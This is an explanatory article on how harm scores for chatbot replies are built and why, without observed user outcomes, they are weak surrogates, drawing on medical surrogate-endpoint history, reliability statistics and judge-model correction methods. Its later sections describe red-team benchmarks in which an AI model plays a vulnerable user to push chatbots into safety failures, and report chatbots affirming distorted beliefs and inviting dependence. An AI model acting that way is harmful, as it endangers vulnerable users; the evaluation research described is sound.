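# Scoring AI responses for harm to users whose reactions are never observed

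## What a harm score for an unobserved user claims

A harm score is a number or label for how harmful an AI response is, or would be, to the user who receives it. Researchers and developers use these scores to test chatbots on subjects like health, debt and mental distress, where a poor answer could reach someone vulnerable. The rater may be a clinician, a lay annotator or a judge model (an AI model instructed to score another model's responses). In many of these tests, no real person receives the response. The user exists only as a written profile or is played by another AI model, so the score is a prediction that nobody checks.

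An invented exchange shows what goes into a harm score. Late on a Sunday, a woman writes to a chatbot: "They let me go on Friday after nineteen years. I can't see what there is to get up for now. How do you write a CV when you've only had one job?" One possible reply, the CV reply, has a line of sympathy, then advice on grouping nineteen years of work by skill, then a template. Another, the check-in reply, leaves the CV for later and has a direct question about whether she is thinking of ending her life, a crisis line number, and a question about who is with her tonight.

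Many clinicians would probably prefer the check-in reply, but it could go badly if she literally meant her remark about getting up. She might feel that a machine has misread her and close the window without the CV or the phone number.

### From the message to the number

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to its judge model, so its method can serve for the walk-through. The judge model, OpenAI's o3, receives the woman's message, a profile of her, the reply, and a rubric (the written scoring criteria). Suppose that in the profile she is 52, lives alone, has no savings and stopped taking antidepressants last month. (In the study, people with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles.) The judge model then rates, from 1 to 7, how likely harm is for this user, how severe it could be, and how adequate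 the reply's safeguards are.

Fixed rules turn those ratings into an overall safety score, also from 1 to 7. Suppose the CV reply gets 4 for likelihood, 6 for severity and 2 for safeguards. The severity rating puts the overall score at 2 or 3, and the weak safeguards lower it by another point or two, to 1 ("highly dangerous") or 2 ("unsafe"). The check-in reply, with 2 for likelihood, 3 for severity and 6 for safeguards, scores 6 or 7.

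A harm score can't be interpreted without knowing its scale. A 5 means "safe" on the overall scale but probable harm on the likelihood scale. Even careful researchers can confuse a scale's direction. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports three psychiatrists' ratings of 360 AI replies to invented messages. In its printed rubric, 1 on the severity scale means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm, but its results section treats higher ratings as more harm. One psychiatrist's average of 4.73, the highest of the three, could therefore mean that this psychiatrist saw either the most harm or the least.

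The score also depends heavily on the user's profile. When Kempermann and colleagues added a highly vulnerable user's profile, the average score for the same replies fell from about 5 to about 3. One of their profiles describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym, and the reply explains how to run a calorie deficit. The judge model gave such advice a 5 without any information about the user and a 2 or 3 with the profile. Adding the profile seems to improve the scoring, but no 17-year-old read the reply, and Kempermann and colleagues never validated their judge model against human experts.

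### Breach, forecast and effect

Suppose the CV reply receives a harm score of 2. A reader who sees that score in a table of results could interpret it in three ways.

A harm score could mean that the reply breaks a professional standard, for example by not responding to a user's hint of hopelessness. StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, defines the standard of care as what a reasonable physician in the community, with similar training and experience, would provide. A rater can check for a breach using only the text and the standard. Which standard to use is less obvious because, as Jafari and colleagues point out, existing clinical guidelines are for people who manage a patient's care over time, not for single passages of machine text.

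The 2 could also be an expert's forecast, usually a conditional one, that the reply will do harm. Jafari and colleagues define severity as the size of the harm that could occur if the user follows the response, and likelihood as the probability that the user acts on the harmful content. The rater has to picture the user to estimate either one, and one of their psychiatrists remarked, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

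Or the 2 could mean that the reply harmed somebody. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes several recent lawsuits that make this kind of claim, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots caused or contributed to suicide deaths. Only this claim needs an observed outcome, which is something measured in the recipient afterwards, such as distress, suicidal thoughts, a changed belief or an act.

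Medicine and law treat these claims separately because, in practice, one is often true when another is not. A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States must prove a duty, a breach, causation and damages, each with its own evidence. An explanation from LSU Law uses the case of a motorcyclist who loses a leg after a long stay in intensive care, where the staff repeatedly gave him the wrong dose of blood-pressure medicine. The breach and the injury are clear, but he still has to show that he would have kept the leg if he had been given the right dose.

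Harm can also occur without a breach. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a patient-safety primer, describes a man who had a stroke during a heart examination that he needed and that his doctors performed properly. It also describes an error that injured no one, in which a nurse hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed, who notices and does not take them. The CV reply might also be a harmless error, if the woman sends off an application on Monday and feels somewhat better. The check-in reply might be appropriate and still cause harm, as the heart examination did.

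*What is an error?*, a review of the medical literature, found that researchers had defined errors as failed processes without linking them to later harm, and that no study had directly examined how errors relate to adverse events.

The scoring rules of Kempermann and colleagues mix two of the three claims. The safeguards rating is close to a judgment about standards, while the likelihood and severity ratings are forecasts. The overall score combines these ratings, and no part of it measures an effect on anyone.

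### Harm as a comparison

The woman would probably have felt bad on Monday whatever the chatbot wrote, because she had lost her job. To say that the CV reply harmed her is to say that she felt worse than she would have felt after something else. In symbols, let Y be her distress on Monday on a scale from 0 to 10. Then

harm of the CV reply = Y(after the CV reply) − Y(after the alternative).

If her distress would be 7 after the CV reply and 5 after the check-in reply, the CV reply does her 2 points of harm compared with the check-in reply. If her distress would be 8 after no reply, the CV reply does her 1 point of good compared with not replying. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, states the general rule that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

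So someone has to choose the alternative, and philosophers disagree about how. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines a man who cheers up a sad friend with kind words. Had he not spoken, he would have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. Compared with the meal, the kind words harmed her, which Immerman finds absurd. He instead compares an act with doing nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) formally defines harm for use with AI systems by comparing the chosen action with a "default action" that has to be specified for each setting.

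For a chatbot, the default might be a different reply, a refusal or silence, and whether a reply counts as harmful can depend on which default is chosen. By Immerman's test, the CV reply is harmless as long as it is better for the user than silence. A psychiatrist may object that the reply harmed her by missing a chance to point her towards help, but this makes sense only if the default is a better reply.

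Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. If he is right, there may be no fact about how this woman would have felt after the other reply. Comparing the averages of two groups does not require such a fact about any one person.

Even if the fact exists, nobody can observe it. She gets only one reply on that Sunday night, so her Monday after the other reply never happens. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test can measure how well the child does after that programme, but not how well the same child would have done after the standard one. Sending the woman both replies in turn would not help, because she would already have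 read the first when she read the second.

A simulated user, an AI model that plays a person with a given profile, does not have this limitation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran conversations with a simulated teenager up to a chosen point, then continued several versions from there, changing what the teenager wrote. The same method could be used to vary the chatbot's reply. The result, however, is still text generated by a model. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) warns that its simulated users are approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients.

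With real people, researchers get around the problem by randomly assigning one of two replies to each of many people and comparing the average outcomes. This estimates how the replies' effects differ on average, but not how they would differ for any one person.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a test in which half the users do well under each of two versions. Switching versions may have affected no one, or it may have helped half the users and hurt the other half. The data are the same in both cases, so the share of people harmed could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, and a larger trial would not narrow the range. Information about the users can narrow it if it predicts who does well under which version. When bad outcomes are rare, the range is small in absolute terms. If 2 per cent of people do badly after either reply, switching replies harms at most 2 per cent, but it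 could account for all of those bad outcomes or none of them.

"Harm" therefore has two meanings at the level of a population: some people end up worse off than they would have been, or people end up worse off on average. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counting the people harmed can give circular rankings. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
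|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance, 1/2 recover with side-effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance, 1/6 recover fully |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. If the six possible results are scored from 1 (death) to 6 (full recovery), all three options average exactly 3.5. A rater who compares chatbot replies in pairs, asking which would hurt more people, could end up with the same kind of circular ranking. Average scores cannot produce a circular ranking, and a randomised trial can estimate them, but someone has to decide how much worse a death is than a drug-resistant infection.

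### Why the outcome is usually missing

All this assumes that somebody measured an outcome. For chatbot replies that is the exception.

A user's conversation with a chatbot is private, and the company that runs the chatbot holds the record. Kempermann and colleagues wanted to know what people disclose when they ask for advice, but studying real prompts raised ethical and practical difficulties, so they surveyed people about what they would disclose. Even the record would reveal little about whether a response harmed the user, because it ends when she closes the window and no one is scheduled to see her afterwards.

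Some harm also takes a long time to appear. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave the example of a reassuring reply that feels supportive but delays treatment for years.

The worst outcomes are rare, which makes them hard to study. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 attempts suicide in the month after a conversation like this one, and a bad reply doubles the rate. A researcher who followed 1,000 recipients of an ordinary reply would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling, the researcher would need roughly 235,000 people for each reply. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate, something more frequent or quicker to observe that stands in for the outcome.

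It would also be unethical for a researcher who already believes the CV reply is dangerous to send it to people at risk and count what follows. Studies can avoid this problem by not involving those people. The study by Jafari and colleagues was exempt from ethics review because the psychiatrists rated AI text and the research involved no human subjects. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) likewise states in its ethics statement that all its conversations are synthetic. This approach protects people at risk, but it leaves no users whose outcomes could be measured.

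### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Without outcome data, researchers mostly compare raters with each other. Reliability is how closely repeated scores, or different raters' scores, agree. Validity is how well a score tracks what it is supposed to measure. If three psychiatrists all give the CV reply a 2, the score is reliable. Whether it is valid depends on what the score is taken to mean. It may correctly report that the reply breached a standard but be a poor guide to how the reply's readers fare.

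Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the ratings of severity and likelihood correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly treated them as separate questions. A high correlation between two raters does not mean that they agree. If one rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the raters differ by two points on every reply.

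The intraclass correlation (ICC) does count that gap. The single-rater form that Jafari and colleagues used gives 0.33 for these six ratings. An ICC can be read as the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items. Their overall figure was 0.269, so about 27 per cent of the variation came from differences between the replies and the rest from disagreement and error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

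Kappa is a similar measure for categories, and it corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each label 10 of 100 replies harmful, and they agree on 5 harmful replies and 85 harmless ones. They agree 90 per cent of the time. If each had chosen 10 replies at random, they would have agreed 82 per cent of the time on average. Kappa divides the 8 points they gained over chance by the 18 points they could have gained, which gives 0.44. For comparison, Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

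The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With two harmful replies and three harmless ones, there are six pairs to rank, and a judge model that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. Someone must sort the replies into harmful and harmless before the AUC can be computed. If clinicians sorted them by reading them, the 0.83 measures how well the judge model reproduces the clinicians' opinion. It measures how well the model predicts harm only if the sorting was based on what happened to the recipients.

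## When a score can stand in for an outcome

For decades, medical researchers have measured surrogates, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of outcomes such as strokes and deaths. Statisticians' work on when to trust a surrogate applies fairly directly to harm scores.

### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs stopped the extra beats, so many cardiologists concluded that these drugs would save lives. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs. A few doctors wanted a trial, but NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recounts that many others thought it would be unethical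 because they were sure the drugs worked.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the doubters' concern. Its investigators first checked that a drug could suppress a patient's extra heartbeats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, a difference of about 48 deaths per 1,000 patients.

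The cardiologists were right that extra heartbeats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. Fleming and Powers think the drugs probably killed people through other effects, which counting extra beats could not detect, although the investigators themselves could not identify the mechanism.

A developer who retrains a chatbot until its harm scores improve relies on the same inference. The developer assumes that because users who get well-scored replies tend to do well, users of the better-scoring version will do better. If anything, the harm score is a weaker surrogate than the extra beats, which occurred in the patient's own heart after the patient took the drug. A rater scores only the reply, perhaps with a profile of the user, so the CV reply gets the same 2 whether it hurts or helps the woman who receives it.

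### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Prentice proposed the first formal test for a surrogate in 1989. By his definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote in their review of the field, a surrogate is valid if a test for "no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test for "no effect on the true outcome". Let Z be the version of the chatbot that a user gets, S the score of the reply, and Y the user's distress on Monday. Prentice's conditions then come to this:

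1. The score predicts distress: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
2. Once the score is known, the version adds nothing: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).
3. Any effect of the version on the score leads to a change in average distress.

The second condition is harder to meet. Among users whose replies scored 4, those who got the old version and those who got the new one must fare equally well. If the new version is colder in a way that the rubric doesn't cover, users whose replies scored 4 may fare worse with it than with the old version. If so, the score can't stand in for the outcome.

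*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. Even meeting it would not prove that a surrogate can stand in for the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes, which can affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

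Fleming and Powers give an example from HIV. Pregnant women with low counts of CD4 immune cells are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, but a drug that raised the count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission. In chatbot data, the user's message could similarly predict both the reply's score and how the user feels later. Someone who writes about a dull week is easy to answer well and will probably feel fine on Monday. A good score for the reply therefore predicts that she will feel fine, even if the reply made no difference.

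### The surrogate paradox

A change can improve a score that correlates with good outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Suppose a new version of a chatbot opens every reply with a paragraph of safety advice. The judge model likes the paragraph and users find it slightly alienating. In these invented figures, a higher score means a safer reply:

| Version | Light messages | Grave messages | Average |
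|---|---|---|---|
| Old | score 5, distress 4 | score 3, distress 6 | score 4, distress 5 |
| New | score 7, distress 4.5 | score 5, distress 6.5 | score 6, distress 5.5 |

The new version raises the average score by 2 points, but it also raises distress by half a point. This happens even though users whose replies scored higher were less distressed, both within each version and in all the data together, where the correlation is about −0.5. A researcher who validated the score by checking that correlation would accept it.

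As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains, a treatment can improve a surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment still worsens the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The paper derives conditions that exclude the paradox and that researchers can test on observed data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes several later attempts to rule out the paradox. These methods help only researchers who have outcome data to test with.

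The Normal Hematocrit trial, which Fleming and Powers describe, is a close medical counterpart to the table. In the trial, 1,233 patients with kidney failure took a drug that raised their hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood. At both the standard and high doses, patients with a higher hematocrit died less often. But the high dose raised hematocrit and also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30 per cent.

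A surrogate can also rank two treatments in the wrong order, which matters for anyone who uses harm scores to choose between models. In a Swedish trial of two whooping-cough vaccines, one produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures but cut cases by only 58 per cent, against 85 per cent for the other. A surrogate can miss a real benefit too. In patients with a rare immune disorder, interferon reduced serious infections by 70 per cent without detectably changing the measures of bacterial killing that the trial's designers had considered using instead of infections. A harm score would likewise miss the benefit of a reply that helps people for reasons outside the rubric.

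### Checking effects across many trials

Later statisticians evaluated surrogates using many trials rather than one. For each trial, they estimated the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the first effect predicts the second across many trials, researchers have some grounds for measuring only the surrogate in the next trial.

Weir and Taylor set out one version of the model, in which the treatment's effect on the outcome in trial i is normally distributed around α + β × (effect on the surrogate), with variance τ². For a perfect surrogate, α is 0, so no effect on the surrogate means no effect on the outcome; β is not 0; and τ² is 0, so the prediction is exact. The usual summary is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. Another is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect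 on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the outcome would improve too.

Germany's health-technology institute, IQWiG, is unusual in setting cut-offs. It treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation with the outcome has a lower end of at least 0.85, and as invalid if that lower end is 0.7 or below. Most surrogates in use have never been tested this way. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 American cancer-drug authorisations based on surrogates. Of these, 61 per cent had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality, and 5 per cent had a high one.

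Blood pressure has been validated as a stand-in for some outcomes, but this took a lot of evidence. In 2005 an American advisory committee considered randomised trials with 500,000 patients in total, covering each class of drug separately. Even with that much evidence, Fleming and Powers report that effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly. A harm score might similarly predict distress but not suicide attempts.

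Validating a surrogate for one kind of treatment does not validate it for another either. Cholesterol had a good record as a surrogate outcome for judging statins. Torcetrapib, from a different class of drugs, improved cholesterol further when patients took it with a statin, but the trial ended early because the drug increased mortality. Similarly, a judge model that predicted outcomes for one generation of chatbots would need checking again on the next, particularly if developers had trained the new chatbots to score well.

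Weir and Taylor describe a three-level hierarchy of evidence for surrogates. The lowest level is biological plausibility, the middle is an association between surrogate and outcome in individuals, and the highest is agreement across randomised trials between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and its effects on the outcome. A harm score that researchers have compared only with other raters' scores is at the lowest level, with psychological plausibility in place of biological. Reaching the highest level would require many trials that randomly assigned real users to different replies and measured how they fared.

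### How far reliability limits validity

Before a score can track an outcome, it has to be reasonably repeatable. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, clinicians who rated the same chatbot replies had a single-rater ICC of 0.31. Treat each rating as a stable part, which depends on the reply, plus random error. The stable part then supplies 31 per cent of the variation, and a single rating correlates with it at √0.31, or about 0.56. In general,

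correlation of rating with true effect = √reliability × correlation of stable part with true effect.

The last term can't exceed 1, so one clinician's ratings can correlate with the replies' true effects at 0.56 at most. Reaching 0.56 would require clinicians to be right about everything except their random errors. If the stable part of their ratings correlates with the true effects at 0.5, the correlation for a single clinician's ratings is only 0.28.

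Averaging ratings reduces random error. With five raters whose errors are independent, reliability rises from 0.31 to 5 × 0.31 / (1 + 4 × 0.31), or about 0.69, and the ceiling on the score's correlation with the true effect rises to √0.69, or about 0.83. But if the stable part of the ratings correlates with the true effect at 0.5, the five-rater average correlates with it at about 0.42, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 0.5.

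Mistakes that raters share remain after averaging, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) counts them as agreement. For example, if clinicians generally overestimate how much a crisis line number helps, they will all make the same error on the same replies.

Panels of judge models may be especially prone to this, since similar models can make similar mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. A standard formula for the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. For 32 judges and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.

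### Averages and rare outcomes

Even a score that predicts average effects perfectly can fail to detect harm to the users it is meant to protect. Suppose 1,000 users get a new reply, and researchers measure distress with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. The reply lowers distress by 1 point in 900 users and raises it by 8 points in the other 100. Average distress falls by 0.1 points, because the decreases add up to 900 points and the increases to only 800.

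A trial that reported only the average would find a tiny benefit. If the researchers had recorded beforehand who belonged to the 100, they could find the 8-point harm in that group. The average also depends on who happens to use the chatbot. If 12 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way instead of 10, the same reply would raise average distress by 0.08 points.

A researcher can't rule out harm to some users by showing that the score improved for everyone. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even when it worsens nobody's surrogate (the measure used in place of the outcome, like the score here) and a better surrogate harms nobody. This can happen if the treatment also affects the outcome in some way that doesn't involve the surrogate.

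With rare outcomes the trouble is sample size. Suppose 1.0 per cent of vulnerable users harm themselves in the month after one reply and 1.2 per cent after another. Among a million such users, the difference would be 2,000 people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs, for each reply,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600 people.

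A trial of that size would produce, on average, about 426 cases after the first reply and 511 after the second. The gap of 85 is 2.8 times the typical chance variation of about 30, which is the multiple needed to meet both conditions (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power).

A trial could detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in a distress score with about 390 people per reply, far fewer than it would need to detect a difference in suicide attempts. Researchers therefore have the most reason to use a surrogate for outcomes like suicide attempts, but validating the surrogate would also take very large trials.

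### Correcting judge scores with observed outcomes

Researchers can have a judge model score a large set of conversations, follow up a small random sample of the recipients, and use the sample's outcomes to correct the scores. This takes less work than measuring everyone's outcome. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this with valid confidence intervals and no assumptions about how the predictions were produced.

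For yes-or-no labels, the estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) subtracts the judge's average error in the small set from its rate in the large one. For example, a judge model might flag 12 per cent of 10,000 conversations as having left the user worse off. Researchers follow up 400 other users, chosen at random, and find that 68 (17 per cent) were worse off by some agreed measure, while the judge flagged 44 (11 per cent). The judge's rate in this sample is 6 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 12 + 6 = 18 per cent.

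How much the judge helps depends on how many of its flags were correct. If 40 of its 44 flags were correct, the 95 per cent interval is 18 per cent plus or minus 2.8 points. The 400 follow-ups alone would give plus or minus 3.7 points, and the researchers would need about 300 more to match the narrower interval without the judge. If only 24 of the flags were correct, the interval widens to plus or minus 3.9 points, which is worse than using the follow-ups alone.

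A refined version, PPI++, avoids most of that loss by giving less weight to a weak judge's scores. But it still gains little from a judge whose scores carry little information. In an experiment in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ was only marginally better than using the human labels alone.

Worse errors arise when researchers reuse a correction from one chatbot on another. An older formula takes the judge's hit rates from a labelled sample and works backwards to the true rate:

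true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. When the judge is poor, the denominator is close to zero, so a small error in sensitivity or specificity causes a large error in the estimate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology exam questions with known answers. The model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge model's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same hit rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The shared correction increased the error because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++, with separate labels for each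 model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) explicitly treat judge scores as surrogates and check for this failure. They fit a curve from the judge's score to the true label on a small sample, then use fresh labels from each new model to test whether the curve's average error is still zero. If it isn't, they refit the curve or do not report an absolute value. On 4,961 prompts, with labels for 5 per cent of the data, the method ordered pairs of systems correctly 99 per cent of the time. Confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful system that the curve had overrated.

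The "true" labels in that experiment came from GPT-5, so Landesberg and Narayan showed that a cheap judge model can stand in for an expensive one. As with the AUC, the result depends on where the labels come from. Using clinicians' opinions as labels would give only an estimate of those opinions. Even with users' outcomes as labels, the 18 per cent would only be a rate. To measure the effect of the replies, the researchers would also have to assign them at random and compare the corrected rates.

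The method can't be used with simulated users, because there is nobody to follow up with. Real users who answer the follow-up may differ from those who don't. If users in crisis tend not to reply, the correction will be too small, and a larger sample collected the same way won't fix it.

The correction is also weakest for vulnerable users and rare outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan warn that an average error of zero does not guarantee accuracy within subgroups or at the extremes, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. They suggest checking the error in each of ten bands of the score. But a random sample of 400 users would include only about 4 cases of an outcome that affects 1 per cent of them. If 2 per cent of users had psychosis, the sample would include about 8 of them, so researchers would have to deliberately recruit many more to get a usable correction for that group.

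## How current tests score replies to simulated or described users

Most chatbot tests have no sample of recipients to correct their scores against. In these tests, either a rater scores a finished reply, often alongside a description of the user, or an AI model plays the user and a judge model scores the conversation.

### Scoring a finished reply against a profile

Human experts sometimes score replies without any description of the user. In a study led by Rachel Draelos and described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), sixteen physicians scored 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions of the sort patients ask. They rated 5 per cent of Claude's answers and 13.5 per cent of GPT-4o's as unsafe. A physician in this position has to guess who is asking, because advice to take ibuprofen for a sore back is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with failing kidneys.

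Kempermann and colleagues studied how much a missing description of the user matters. They gathered 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and had AI models turn the requests for advice into general questions. Two of the researchers then chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt management and home ownership. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without any information about the user.

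The professionals who wrote the profiles came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They had postgraduate degrees, but their professional experience was self-reported. The professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and filled in 14 facts about each. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept the best three profiles for each level and theme, 72 in total.

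The judge model, o3, then scored the replies by the same rules both for a generic user and for the person in a profile. For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from about 5 to about 3 with all three chatbots, for both health and financial advice. With a medium-vulnerability profile, scores for health advice fell to about 4, while those for financial advice hardly changed. With a low-vulnerability profile, the replies scored 5 to 6, no worse than for a generic user.

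Since the replies were identical, the two-point fall comes entirely from o3 scoring them differently. It shows that o3 takes the profile into account, but not that it does so correctly. A judge model might mark down almost any reply when the profile mentions debt, illness and isolation. Such a bias could also produce a consistent fall across chatbots and subjects, which Kempermann and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence that their judge model is reliable.

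In their second study, the researchers tested whether the problem would go away if users told the chatbot about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and scored the new replies. They chose the facts using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by how much they matter for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. These rankings can differ. For example, the woman with the CV might never think to mention that she stopped taking antidepressants, though a clinician might rank that fact near the top.

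Neither list fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the profile. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic prompts are not enough and that evaluators need to see the user's circumstances. That seems like good advice for evaluators, since a rater who knows nothing about the user can't take kidney disease or an eating disorder into account.

The gap itself is harder to interpret. The chatbots may have ignored relevant facts or lacked facts that nobody disclosed, or o3 may give low scores to replies to vulnerable people whatever those replies contain. To find out, researchers could have experts write replies using the whole profile and mix these in with the chatbots' replies. If o3 also gave the experts' replies a 3, the gap would mostly reflect the judge model.

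### Letting a model play the user

A single reply can't show how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, describes a system called SIM-VAIL that tests longer exchanges. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers combine one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intents. The user may want agreement with a distorted belief, reassurance, a chatbot to depend on, help in playing down symptoms, permission for something risky, or praise for an extreme state of mind. This gives 30 profiles.
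2. An AI model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, plays the user. Its instructions are adversarial: it has to stay in character and also steer the chatbot towards a safety failure.
3. The conversation runs for up to ten turns, each with one message and one reply. It ends early if the model playing the user decides that the chatbot has failed.
4. A judge model scores every turn, and then the whole conversation, from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of psychiatric risk. These include a poor response to self-harm, agreement with maladaptive beliefs, and inviting the user to depend on the chatbot.

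Using nine chatbots and three runs per profile, the researchers collected 810 conversations totaling 6,329 turns. Their broadest measure, "concerning behavior", was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best, at 1.02.

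The simulated user was therefore also Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic models judged the replies. To check for favouritism, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the judge. Its score rose to 1.9. They say that this rules out an effect of using models from one family, because the score is still lower than the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot, GPT-5. But the 3.02 comes from the original set-up. A fair comparison would test every chatbot in both set-ups, particularly as the change nearly doubled the score of the only one retested.

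Scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, and rose fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong almost immediately, and some worsened and then recovered. Part of the rise may come from the test's design, because the simulated user keeps pushing for a failure and stops when it gets one, so the worst reply will often come at the end of the conversation.

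In control conversations, a simulated adult in good mental health pursued the same six intents, and scores for concerning behaviour were lower. The researchers take this to mean that the risks are specific to vulnerable users. It could also mean that the judge model rates the same conduct as worse when the user seems ill, as o3 may have done.

In another experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote a chatbot's reply at an early point of escalation and found less concerning behaviour in its later messages. This is useful to developers because it suggests that one bad reply makes the next more likely. It doesn't show whether the rewritten reply would make a person calmer or less convinced of a delusion.

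### Scripts, old transcripts and other simulated users

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) has much the same structure as SIM-VAIL but covers only suicide risk. AI models play people who differ in how much danger they are in and how openly they discuss it, and a judge model scores every conversation with the same clinical rubric. *K-Bench* (2026) adds self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, in conversations of up to 20 turns. It reports that current models "can perform remarkably well" in these conversations.

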